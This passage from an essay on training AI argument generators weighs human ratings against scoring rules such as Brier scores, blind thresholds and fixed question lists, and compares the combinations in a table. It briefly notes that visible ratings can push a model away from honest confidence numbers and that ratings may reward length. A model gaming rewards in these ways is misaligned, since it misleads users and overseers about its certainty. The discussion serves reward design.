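An argument generator would need a similar list of questions and a source of answers. For congestion charges, a developer could take the questions from official evaluations in other cities, use those cities' results as base rates, and score the argument once the evaluation of the new charge appears. A novel policy would have no earlier evaluations to use.

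### What ratings can still add

The main argument for keeping ratings is that they capture relevance, clarity and completeness, which no scoring rule measures. This is true when the writer chooses the claims to be scored, but only partly true when the score is based on a fixed list of questions. The list determines what is relevant, and leaving out a known answer lowers the writer's score. The student who stayed silent, for example, got 0.5 instead of 0.7. Clarity also counts to some extent, because a language model may mark a muddled passage as silent on a question. But it may also understand a passage that most people would find confusing.

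Factual questions cannot show whether an argument's premises support its conclusion, or whether it treats opposing values fairly. Someone has to judge those qualities, and the forecasting studies suggest that the judgements will be noisy and may reward length. It is therefore sensible to use ratings narrowly, by asking raters specific questions, such as whether the conclusion follows if the premises are true. A developer could also keep the texts the same length.

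The table compares the ways of combining the two kinds of reward. All of them except the one in the second row also require the developer to know how the claims or questions resolved.

| Combination | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Visible confidence, with the rating added to the Brier score | Pressure to improve every text | Honest numbers, if raters respond to them |
| Either of Leng and colleagues' corrections | Training on claims that never resolve | The direct link between confidence and truth |
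| Blind rating added to correctness and Brier | Honest numbers and pressure to improve | Ratings of how well the text explains its doubts, and protection against popular but doubtful claims |
| Blind threshold with correctness and Brier | Honest numbers and a minimum quality | Improvement above the minimum |
| Proper score on a fixed list of questions | Relevance and completeness | Credit for good points that aren't on the list |
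| The same score, fitted to ratings | The raters' priorities among the questions | Whatever the raters value that the questions don't cover |

For most argument generators, the blind threshold looks like the best starting point, with a fixed list of questions where earlier evaluations exist. A developer can check this choice before training by collecting ratings for a few hundred texts whose claims have already resolved. If ratings above the bottom third are unrelated to accuracy, as in the older tournament, a threshold discards little useful information. If ratings keep rising with accuracy, as in the 2025 data, a small blind bonus is probably worth the added risk.
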